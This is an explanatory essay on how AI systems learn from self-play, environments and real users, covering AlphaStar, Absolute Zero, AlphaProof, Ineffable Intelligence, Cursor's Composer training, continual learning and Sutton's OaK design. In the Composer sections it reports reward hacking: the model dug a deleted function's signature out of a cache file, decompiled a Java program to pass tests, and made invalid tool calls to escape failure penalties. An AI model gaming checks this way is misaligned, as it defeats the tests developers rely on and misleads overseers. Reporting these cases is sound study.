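StarCraft II is harder to learn through self-play alone. It is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It has exact rules and a winner, but each player sees only part of the map, so a program can't predict the result of an action without guessing what its opponent is doing. Each player also issues thousands of commands in a match, and random commands hardly ever amount to a plan, so the results of early matches would contain little information about good play.

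An equal opponent is also less useful in StarCraft. An early attack may beat a player who concentrates on the economy, that player may beat one who invests in defenses, and the defensive player may beat the early attack. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies forever, beating its previous version each time without getting better overall.

DeepMind dealt with both problems in AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. DeepMind (2019) first trained an agent to imitate recorded matches between people. With imitation alone, this agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a mid-level human player, in 95% of matches. The developers then trained many agents against one another in a league, so each had to cope with a range of strategies, not only its own latest one. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using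 multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. Even the final version of the league started only from agents trained on human matches (DeepMind, October 2019).

DeepMind found human games useful for training AlphaStar, but this doesn't show that StarCraft requires them. OpenAI Five, a program for the similarly complex video game Dota 2, started from random play and beat the world champions in 2019. However, OpenAI limited the choice of characters and added rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold. People who knew the game had to decide which achievements deserved a reward. When a game doesn't provide enough guidance by itself, developers tend to add human knowledge through examples or through the reward.

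Self-play is also weaker in games such as Overcooked and Diplomacy, where an agent has to cooperate with people whose habits it has never encountered.

### Tasks that a language model sets itself

Programming and formal mathematics have exact rules, simulation that takes little compute, and clear results, but they have no opponent, so nothing in them automatically gives a learner problems of the right difficulty. People have usually chosen the problems, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had one language model alternate between two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them.

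Every task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might remove duplicate numbers from a list and add up the rest, so that [3, 3, 5] gives 8. In one kind of task, the solver is given the program and the input and must predict the output, 8. In another, it is given the program and the output and must find an input that produces it, so either [3, 3, 5] or [8] would be correct. In the third kind, it is given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on examples it was not given.

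To propose a task of one of the first two kinds, the model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. A Python executor then tests the proposal. The program must run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output twice. That output becomes the answer key, so no person has to supply one. The solver then makes several attempts, which the executor also checks. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.

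The proposer earns its reward from the solver's average success rate, s. If s is 0 or 1, a valid proposal earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 − s. On this formula, the biggest reward goes to a task that the solver gets right exactly once. But the solver usually fails every attempt at a task that hard, and then the proposer earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

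1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task and p is its chance of success on each attempt, the proposer's average reward is 0.07 when p is 1%, 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.10 when p is 90%. The reward peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver manages about one time in four, and it has to write harder ones as the solver improves. This keeps the tasks matched to the solver's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in Go self-play.

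The most prominent result came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had specialized for programming. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model in the study that had used human-written questions. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although self-play used only coding tasks.

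The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the rival model started from the general version of Qwen2.5. The gains that Zhao and colleagues report imply a score of about 46.8 for Absolute Zero from that same version. One model trained on 8,500 human-written questions scored 46.3, and the rival, trained on 57,000, scored 48.6. On a Llama model, self-set tasks raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while human-written questions raised it to 20.5. So when the starting model is the same, self-set tasks work about as well as human-written ones, and sometimes a little worse, which is still a strong result for a method that needs no supply of questions.

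"Zero" in the title refers to the data added after pretraining. The model has to write working Python from its first proposal, which it can do only because it has already learned from a great deal of human code. Better starting models also gained more. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while the Llama model improved by 3.2. Each model gave only one answer per test question, so the results don't show how much of the gain was new ability and how much was existing ability made more reliable.

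AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's method with a language model. It treats proving a theorem as a single-player game, in which each move is a step in a Lean proof and the program wins when Lean accepts the proof. People have written far too few problems in Lean to train such a system, so its developers translated ordinary mathematical statements automatically. Nature Asia (2025) reports a total of 80 million. A faulty translation can still be useful practice, because Lean can check a proof of the translated statement even if its meaning differs from the original.

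*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and learns from them (Particle.news, *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*). Given a claim about all whole numbers, such a system might first practice on the even ones, or try to prove a weaker claim. The variants again create the gradual increase in difficulty that an equal opponent provides in self-play.

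DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry program, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These results were new, but people had posed every problem and built the formal language in which the system could check its work.

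The systems differ in which parts of their training came from people.

| System | Starting network | Tasks or opponents | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Random weights | The program itself | Rules of the game |
| AlphaStar | Trained to imitate human matches | A league of agents | Result of the match |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language model | Written by the model | Python |
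| AlphaProof | Pretrained language model | Translated human mathematics and the system's own variants | Lean |

Only the board-game programs learned without human examples. The language-model systems support the weaker conclusion that, after pretraining, a model can generate much of its own further training material wherever a program can check the results.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver wants to build a system that learns without any human data. In April 2026 his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The company will need much of the money for computation, since its system will have to generate everything it learns from. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is providing money and access to the country's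 largest AI supercomputers. In June Ineffable also chose Google Cloud to supply computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Ineffable calls the system it wants to build a "superlearner." Sequoia Capital describes a plan that uses neither pretraining nor imitation, and expects the superlearner to start with elementary motor skills. From there, it could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and go beyond them. It would learn all this in "a world built to teach it." In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said this world would consist of simulations in which agents pursue goals and collaborate, but he gave few details.

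Silver argues against human data by calling it "a kind of fossil fuel," a shortcut that has helped AI progress a great deal, whereas a system that learns for itself has a fuel that never runs out. He also argues that a system inherits the errors of its sources. A language model in a society of flat-Earthers would keep believing the Earth was flat unless it could interact with the world, even if it kept improving its own code. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* states the company's thesis more generally, saying that human knowledge sets the upper limit on intelligence.

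The flat-Earth example gives a good reason to add experience but little reason to remove human data. Suppose the model could measure the shadows of identical poles in distant cities, and RL rewarded it for predicting their lengths. Its predictions would fail until it took the curve of the Earth into account. A model that had read the society's geometry books could probably make this correction much sooner than one that had to invent geometry first. The example works only because the model can't act, and most developers of language models already train them to act.

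Silver's case for leaving out human data altogether depends on the stronger claim that such data does lasting harm, even when a great deal of experience follows. AlphaGo is the main evidence for this. Sequoia credits the switch from human games to pure self-play with raising the program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But the ratings in the Nature paper by Silver and colleagues suggest that most of this increase had other causes.

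The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, a gain of 1,446 points, after a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. DeepMind therefore achieved 1,119 of those points while still using human data. Master also kept some hand-designed features from the older program, so the remaining 327 points may not all come from dropping the human games.

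The remaining difference was large enough for AlphaGo Zero to beat Master 89 games to 11, which fits Silver's view that human examples can hold a system back. But Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0. Human games may have slowed its learning or left it with some bad habits, but they did not keep it at a human level once it trained by self-play. The same is true in mathematics, where AlphaProof started from a language model trained on human text and its successor solved Erdős problems that no person had solved.

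### The first reward

A language model that skipped pretraining would also have trouble getting started. Suppose it chooses from 50,000 tokens, and the only reward is for one particular answer, ten tokens long. An untrained model picks tokens more or less at random, so its chance of producing that answer is

(1/50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷.

At a billion attempts per second, the model would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years on average to succeed once, and it would learn nothing until then. A pretrained model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

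The exact figure depends on the task. An answer such as 408 may be a single token, which the untrained model would produce once in 50,000 attempts. Most questions also have more than one acceptable answer, but even a trillion acceptable answers would raise the original figure to only about 10⁻³⁵. The problem is hard because untrained behavior so rarely earns any reward, not because there are so many possibilities. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet untrained play earns a reward in half of all games.

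The calculation doesn't refute Ineffable's plan, because a superlearner would not have to begin with English sentences. It does mean the company has to find another way for early behavior to earn rewards. Researchers have three main ideas for this.

A curriculum starts with tasks that random behavior can solve and gradually makes them harder. If the model earned a reward for each correct token in order, it would need about 50,000 attempts per token, or 500,000 for the whole ten-token answer, which is easily feasible. However, the checker can give this kind of credit only if it already has the answer, so the method doesn't work for unsolved problems. Tasks that the model sets itself could help later, but a random network can't write the valid programs that Absolute Zero starts from, so people would probably have to design the early curriculum. They could do this without giving the system any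 human text, though their knowledge would still shape what it learned.

*Intrinsic reward* comes from the learning process itself. An agent might build a world model and earn a reward whenever the model fails to predict what happens. It would then explore without any outside goal. A well-known flaw is that such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which never becomes predictable. Rewarding the agent for *improving* its predictions mostly avoids this, because it can't get better at predicting static. But a simulated world contains endless things to learn, and curiosity alone gives the agent no particular reason to study mathematics rather than exactly how sand falls.

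*Starting from motor skills* makes rewards more frequent. When an agent moves its arm, something nearly always changes, and the agent can be rewarded if its hand gets closer to an object. An infant learns to reach this way long before it can answer a question. But Ineffable also needs a sequence of tasks that leads from reaching for objects to proving theorems, with rewards along the way, and it has not described one. Agents that need to cooperate might invent a language, as Silver's plan for collaborating agents seems to allow, but it would not be English. Someone would still have to teach the superlearner a human language, or learn its language, before it could explain a discovery.

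In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, the investors Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues answer that evolution has already done all of this, with no existing intelligence to imitate. Creatures acted in the world, and survival was the feedback. Over billions of years, this produced minds that can discover mathematics on about 20 watts of power. The argument does show that intelligence can arise without human data, because it has happened at least once.

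The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure leaves out the billions of years of evolution that produced the brain. It therefore doesn't show that learning without human data would take a practical amount of computing. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth because it inherits most of what it needs. Animals that learn quickly from experience are therefore poor evidence that a randomly initialized network could do the same.

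That head start may be compact, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits in total. The 10¹³ tokens of human text in the earlier training example could supply about 5,000 times as much. A genome that small can't contain much of what an adult knows, so it must mainly specify a body, some basic drives and a brain that learns well. Researchers could try to provide the same things without human data by designing the network, the reward and the learning algorithm, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did when they gave it search and a network suited to a grid.

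This is probably the best defense of Ineffable's approach, but it means the company has to search for a learning system as good as the one evolution found. NVIDIA, which is developing computing infrastructure with Ineffable, acknowledges that learning from such unfamiliar experience may require new network designs and training algorithms. A small amount of information can take a very long time to find, as the ten-token answer shows.

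The example of human beings also supports pretraining in one respect. The people who discovered calculus learned from parents, teachers and books, and built on centuries of other people's mathematics, rather than working everything out from their own experience. Humanity as a whole had nobody to copy, so a large population of simulated agents might in principle repeat its history. But that would be much more work than training a single agent, and it took humans many thousands of years after their brains had reached their present size.

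As of early December 2026, news coverage of Ineffable had described its funding, partners and staff, but no research results. Some of its staff have already seen how much harder self-play becomes outside board games. Kahn reports that three of the six "cofounders" the company had added by September worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning on that project and will do the same at Ineffable.

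A useful early test would be whether learning in one simulated world helps an agent learn much faster in a very different one. AlphaZero did not have to transfer what it learned from one game to another, because DeepMind trained a separate network from random weights for each game. A superlearner that starts with motor skills could reach mathematics only if what it learned at each stage helped it with the next.

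## Learning by acting in environments and in the world

Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a simulated world in which a system can learn from scratch. Most companies that train AI agents instead start with a pretrained language model and let it practice in environments. Much of this practice involves writing software, because a computer can hold the code, tools and tests.

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, has described its environments in unusual detail. Its Composer models write and repair software inside the editor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the editor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

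### How a coding environment works

The starting state is a working copy of a software project on an isolated virtual computer. Many projects don't run when first downloaded, because they depend on other programs, databases or accounts. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Cursor used an earlier model, Composer 1.5, to set up environments for Composer 2. One agent studies the project and proposes ten commands that should work after setup, with the expected output of each. A second agent receives three of the ten and installs whatever they need. If something is missing, it makes a substitute, such as a placeholder image or a fake database table. If the commands still fail after five rounds, Cursor discards the environment, because an agent that can't run the project may have no way to earn a reward.

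Composer's tools let it read and edit files, run commands, and search the project and the web. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor filters the agents' internet traffic to limit any effect on outside systems. It also runs a copy of its own servers so that the tools behave as they do for customers. This realism matters because a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model may then try tricks to raise its reward.

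An episode starts with a request, such as fixing a school's order form that accepts −5 boxes of pencils. Composer finds the form's code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it judges the fix complete. If a hard task fills its context, the text it can work with at one time, Composer writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favors summaries that keep the information needed for later work.

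The reward depends on whether the code is correct, but also on whether it is concise and follows good engineering practice. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, this becomes x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort then costs 0.5 and the tenth costs only 0.009, so the model learns to finish easy jobs quickly without giving up on long ones.

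After each attempt, the environment resets. Cursor can start more than 500 virtual computers per second in each of its clusters, and can copy one in the middle of a task. Every attempt in a group therefore begins from the same state, and differences in reward come from what the model did. Composer 2's training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, as GRPO does, but does not divide the difference by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group were correct, but seven scored 1.00 and a slightly wordier one scored 0.99, dividing would give the wordier one an advantage of −2.65, penalizing it as strongly as a single failure among seven successes.

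### Tasks with faulty checks

As Composer improved, it began to solve most of its training tasks, so it could learn little more from them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company made harder tasks, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a project with many tests while keeping the rest working. Composer must then write the feature again, and the tests determine the reward.

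Composer 2.5 found workarounds for some of these tasks. In one case, it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. If it had relied on the tests alone, both workarounds would have been rewarded.

Experience needs quality control, much as human text does, because faulty checks are common even when no model is exploiting them. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* examined three public sets of software tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong repair. A model with 4 billion weights scored 62.0% on a standard test of software repair after training on unfiltered tasks, and 65.0% after training on tasks that Snowflake had filtered and repaired.

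### How Composer combines text and practice

Cursor trained Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, but with 20 times as much RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that this post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For this product at least, the prediction that most training compute would go to later stages had come true by February 2026.

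Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson told users only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. By these figures, Composer 2 took about 4 times the compute of Kimi's pretraining, including that pretraining, and Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times.

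The 85% includes continued pretraining, in which the model predicted a large body of mostly code before RL began, so it is not the share of compute that went to experience. A company that can download its base model, as Cursor could, will naturally put most of its own compute into the later stages. Cursor's figures are therefore a poor guide to how a laboratory that builds everything itself should divide its compute.

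Cursor's own experiment gives a good reason not to neglect the text stage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three versions of a smaller Qwen model, each given a different amount of continued pretraining on code, then a short round of imitation training and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes more generally that lowering the pretraining loss improves later RL. Three versions of one model can't establish how large the effect is, but its direction agrees with the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues.

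More knowledge from text also makes it less likely that every attempt in a group fails, which would teach the model nothing. If a repair takes 20 correct decisions, raising the model's accuracy on each from 90% to 95% cuts the chance that eight attempts all fail from about 35% to 3%. Text and experience are complements in that more of one increases what a developer gets from the other.

The scores of successive Composer models fit this account. On CursorBench, a test made from Cursor's programming sessions, Composer 1 scored 38.0% and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%, so 20 times more RL on the same base added about 6 points. Composer 2, which had a new base (Kimi K2.5), more pretraining on code and another large RL run, scored 61.3%. The new base alone can't explain the jump, because Moonshot's own finished version of Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. Gains were smaller outside Cursor's kind of work. On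 the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi.

Composer 2 also bears on the dispute over whether RL creates ability or only makes a model more consistent. During its RL run, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose on tasks outside the training set. This evidence is valuable because the model has about a trillion weights, far more than most models in earlier experiments. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

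Cursor then returned to pretraining, working with SpaceX's AI division to train a much larger model from scratch. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* puts the compute at 10 to 20 times that of earlier Composers. The result seems to be Grok 4.5, which the two companies released in July 2026 and Cursor called "our most powerful model yet," according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor also had commercial reasons to want its own base model, including criticism for not disclosing its use of Kimi. Still, it probably wouldn't have paid for pretraining on this scale if it considered pretraining nearly worthless.

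### Tasks that a model can repeat cheaply

Models can also practice coding more easily than many other checkable tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel asked in June 2026 why AI had improved much more slowly at operating a computer through its screen than at coding, although a program can check both. He argues that a task must also be "grindable," meaning that a model can make many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always responds in the same way. Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in November 2025 when he called for environments that are resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

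Repetition matters because current models need many attempts to learn. If a domain allows only a few, even a perfect check won't produce fast progress. Patel acknowledges other causes for the slow progress in computer use, such as having less high-quality visual data in pretraining and video quickly filling the context.

Coding meets both conditions. A thousand agents can each receive the same broken order form, and none affects the others.

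Online shopping is as easy to check as coding but harder to repeat. Suppose an agent has to buy 40 boxes of pencils. A program can confirm the order, but a real shop would soon block a thousand agents going through the same checkout, and every successful attempt would cost money. Developers can make the task nearly as repeatable as coding by building copies of shops and other websites, but this currently takes a lot of human work. Patel expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves, and points out that rebuilding a whole application would also give them good practice at coding. However, a copied shop can only test whether the agent ordered the pencils correctly, not whether a real supplier delivers them.

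Laboratory results can be checked, since an instrument can measure how well a new enzyme works, but experiments are slow. If a robot tested 96 samples at a time and each batch took two days, it would need about 300 years to make 5.3 million attempts, the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero had in training. The experiments also couldn't be repeated exactly, because cells and chemicals vary between batches and a used sample can't be restored. A simulation can replace some experiments where scientists understand the chemistry well, but they often run experiments to find out what no simulation can yet predict.

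Patel's hardest cases are building a business and winning an election. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered. He argues that to learn such skills, AI must get much more out of each real attempt.

### When no program can check the result

Sometimes an agent receives plenty of feedback, but none of it reliably shows whether the agent succeeded. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this the absence of an automatic oracle in *Echo*. For example, a program can record everything that happens after an agent edits a report but be unable to tell whether the edit was what the user needed.

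Their solution is to learn from what users do next. They tested it at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, on a model that suggests code as people type. The system records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer finishes that part of the file. Another AI model trims the result to the length a suggestion should be, and further checks remove bad examples. The coding model then trains to produce the code that passes these checks.

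Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model did not raise acceptance just by making only safe suggestions. Among users outside Tencent, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not merely learned the habits of the company's own programmers. Acceptance is still a weaker test than correctness, and Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise.

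Echo learns from use, but it is weak evidence for learning by trial and error. Its training objective is the log-probability of the programmer's final code given the surrounding code, and doesn't include the model's own failed suggestion. By the definitions used for human data and experience, most of what the model learns to reproduce is human data. Deployment allows the collection of unpublished code at the places where programmers needed it.

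Cursor comes closer to trial and error with live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison run on real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

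These gains are modest, but Cursor achieved them without a reset. It averages over a huge number of similar requests, so no user has to make the same request twice. Needing so many requests also limits the method. Patel notes that online learning has so far worked where millions of users supply data for the same objective, as with Cursor's autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. A single school places far too few orders to train its own supplies agent this way.

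Training on interactions with real users can still reward the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded any example in which its coding model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward in both cases.

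### World models

A world model could help an agent learn from scarce experience, because the agent can try out actions in the model before taking one in the world. The supplies agent might predict how long each supplier would take in September, compare several plans and place only the best order. If the delivery then came four days late, the agent would correct the world model as well as its choice of supplier. With only a pass/fail reward, it would have learned that the classrooms ran out of pencils, but not why.

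AlphaGo Zero planned in a similar way, but it had the exact rules of Go. A learned world model makes mistakes, which accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, all 20 steps in a 20-step plan are right only 36% of the time. An agent that trains inside such a model may also learn to exploit its errors, as Composer exploited leftover files.

World models have already worked in small settings. Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only two hours of play and would probably beat a human beginner with the same two hours. For each real step, it played through many imagined ones. Patel suggests that language models might similarly write simulations of the work they encounter and practice in them, which he calls "dreaming." He considers this much more speculative, because a workplace is harder to simulate than an Atari game. Dong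 and colleagues also note that the quality of a simulation limits how useful it is for practice.

### Continual learning and forgetting

Current models mostly learn in separate stages and then keep the same weights while people use them. In continual learning, an agent would keep learning during use, with no final training stage. The main difficulty is that learning something new can damage what a neural network learned earlier, because the same weights support many skills.

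Suppose a program predicts a school's pencil order as w times the number of pupils. Primary schools need 6 pencils per pupil and secondary schools need 2. Training on primary schools moves w to 6. If all the later data come from secondary schools, w moves to 2, and the forecasts for primary schools are now too low by 4 pencils per pupil. The new data contain no primary schools, so they don't reveal this error. Training on both kinds of school together would show that one weight can't fit both, and adding a second weight for the type of school would solve the problem. Pretraining mixes its data in this way, but an agent in the world receives data in the order events happen.

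Models can lose skills even while they practice the same tasks. Snowflake trained a small model on 160 software tasks that it could already solve at least once in four attempts. The model reached about 70% reward with each of two public RL recipes, but its reward collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks with one and fell to 36% within two updates with the other before recovering. Part of the cause was that the software repaired the model's malformed commands and then rewarded it for them. The collapse stopped when Snowflake checked the raw commands, so some apparent forgetting may be an engineering fault.

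Models trained with RL may also forget less than models trained by imitation. Patel argues that RL updates concentrate on what affected the result and leave most other knowledge alone. In Ord's calculation, the small amount of information in each reward looked like a weakness, but it could help a model keep what it already knows.

### Sutton and Javed's program

Richard Sutton thinks continual learning needs a new foundation. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient," according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, after both left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company.

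In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and must keep correcting its approximation for the part it is currently in. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake." The hypothesis gives one reason for this view, because a simulator must leave out most of the world and an agent trained in it may learn the simplifications.

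Composer 2.5 is a good test of this view. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and it scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor changed other parts of the training too, but the synthetic tasks evidently did not ruin the model. They came from real projects with real tests, so they kept much of the world's detail. But the leftover cache files support Sutton and Javed's worry, because they existed only as a side effect of how Cursor made the tasks. Synthetic data seems most useful where developers can copy the real setting closely, which is seldom possible outside software.

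Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is an RL system with a world model. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that all its parts learn continually and that each weight has its own learning rate. In the usual notation, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where L is the error and αᵢ controls how fast weight i changes. Most training methods use one overall rate, sometimes with automatic adjustments. OaK would learn each rate from experience. A weight that supports a lasting fact, such as how to multiply, could then change slowly, while one that tracks a supplier's current prices could change quickly.

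OaK would also invent its own abstractions. According to galtay's outline, the agent creates new features from old ones, ranks them, and sets itself a subproblem for each highly ranked one. It then learns to solve the subproblems, predicts what each solution leads to, and plans with those predictions. In this way, the supplies agent might discover "stock running low" as a useful idea and learn how to prevent it. Sutton's ratings of progress on these steps range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal."

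Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old skills, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm regularly resets a few of the least useful units in a network so that some remain free to learn. The resets directly address a related problem, in which a network becomes unable to learn anything new after long training. It is less clear that they protect old skills, since a unit needed only for an old skill may look useless while the network is doing other tasks.

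Sutton and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single data-center chip of the kind that trains language models can draw 700 watts. So far, the case for Oak Lab rests more on argument than on a demonstration near this scale. Other companies are also pursuing continual learning, including Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs and Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek (Fortune, 2026).

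### The case for many environments and long context

According to Patel, the leading laboratories are mainly betting that none of this requires a fundamentally new approach. If a model practices millions of tasks in thousands of environments, it may learn to handle unfamiliar work in general. It could then learn a particular job by keeping its experience in context, without changing its weights. A new employee may need six months to become useful, so a context window that holds six months of experience might be enough for a model.

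*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* gives this bet some support. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an actor and a reflector. The actor attempted household tasks in a text game or small puzzles on a grid. The reflector read the attempts and wrote instructions for the actor to use on new tasks. The researchers trained only the reflector, using RL. On most kinds of task not seen in training, the trained reflector helped the actor more than an untrained one did. A model can therefore learn to draw lessons from experience and pass them on in words.

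Training the reflector still required repetition. Shalev and colleagues scored each set of instructions by having the actor attempt the same tasks again with the new instructions. The finished reflector doesn't need a second attempt, which makes it useful for work that nobody can repeat, but it learned this skill in environments that reset. This fits the laboratories' hope that practice in simulators will prepare models for the world outside them. It is unknown whether the reflector still works in settings that differ from its training environments as much as an election differs from a text game.

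Memory is a practical obstacle to relying on context. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. At a million tokens a day, 125 working days would take 40 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 0.14 terabytes. Newer designs store much less, and developers can keep summaries in place of the full record, though a summary can omit a detail that later matters. Cursor uses summaries within episodes, and its October 2026 product Projects keeps shared context across months of work, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*.

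Patel thinks models will eventually have to move such lessons into their weights. In his preferred method, the same model is both teacher and student, and the teacher grades the student token by token, but only the teacher has the whole work session in its context. The method needs no automatic check, though the teacher must have learned the right lessons.

Cursor already uses a small version of this to train Composer 2.5. Suppose the model tries to call a nonexistent tool during an episode of several hundred calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and measures how the model's probabilities change. If the reminder lowers the probability of the wrong call from 30% to 1%, training moves the model toward 1% when the reminder is absent. Here Cursor chose the reminder and knew it was correct.

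Patel imagines a combination of the two approaches at the end of 2027. An agent would practice in environments until it was competent enough for real work, then spend a week on a project with someone. If that person approved of the result, the model would absorb what it had learned, and the following week it could attempt something slightly further from its original training. The approval would have to be reliable, but a user who checks the order form may not notice for months that the agent broke the invoices.

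## What it means for an AI system to be human-derived

A system is human-derived to the extent that its knowledge, concepts, language, conduct or goals come from human sources. People can contribute a great deal even to an agent that spends most of its training in environments, by writing the text it starts with, building its software and choosing what to reward. A system's origin doesn't determine how much it resembles people, just as a dolphin looks like a shark but is more closely related to a cow.

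### The parts of human derivation

The agent that orders supplies for a school has several parts that could come from people. Its knowledge includes the September jump in demand, which it could have read about or noticed in the stock counts. Its concepts are categories such as "running low." It may reason in English or in some code of its own. Its conduct includes greeting suppliers by name and asking before it exceeds the budget. Its goals, to save money and keep the classrooms stocked, come from the school. People also built the world it acts in, including the currency, the school calendar and the ordering software.

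These parts can have different origins within one system. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But its problems and proof language came from people.

In practice, an AI system's origin matters mostly as a clue to how closely it resembles humans. Researchers who look inside a model hope to find concepts they recognize. People who work alongside an agent need it to share their habits or adapt to them. Anyone who interprets an agent's behavior by analogy with their own assumes that similar behavior has a similar cause.

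For this last purpose, a human origin can be a drawback. A parrot that says "I'm hungry" may only be copying its owner. A dog's whine at an empty bowl sounds less human but is better evidence of hunger, because the dog didn't get it from human speech. A language model has read many apologies, so imitation is enough to explain why it writes that it regrets a mistake. If a system with no human data did something like apologizing, imitation of people couldn't be the reason.

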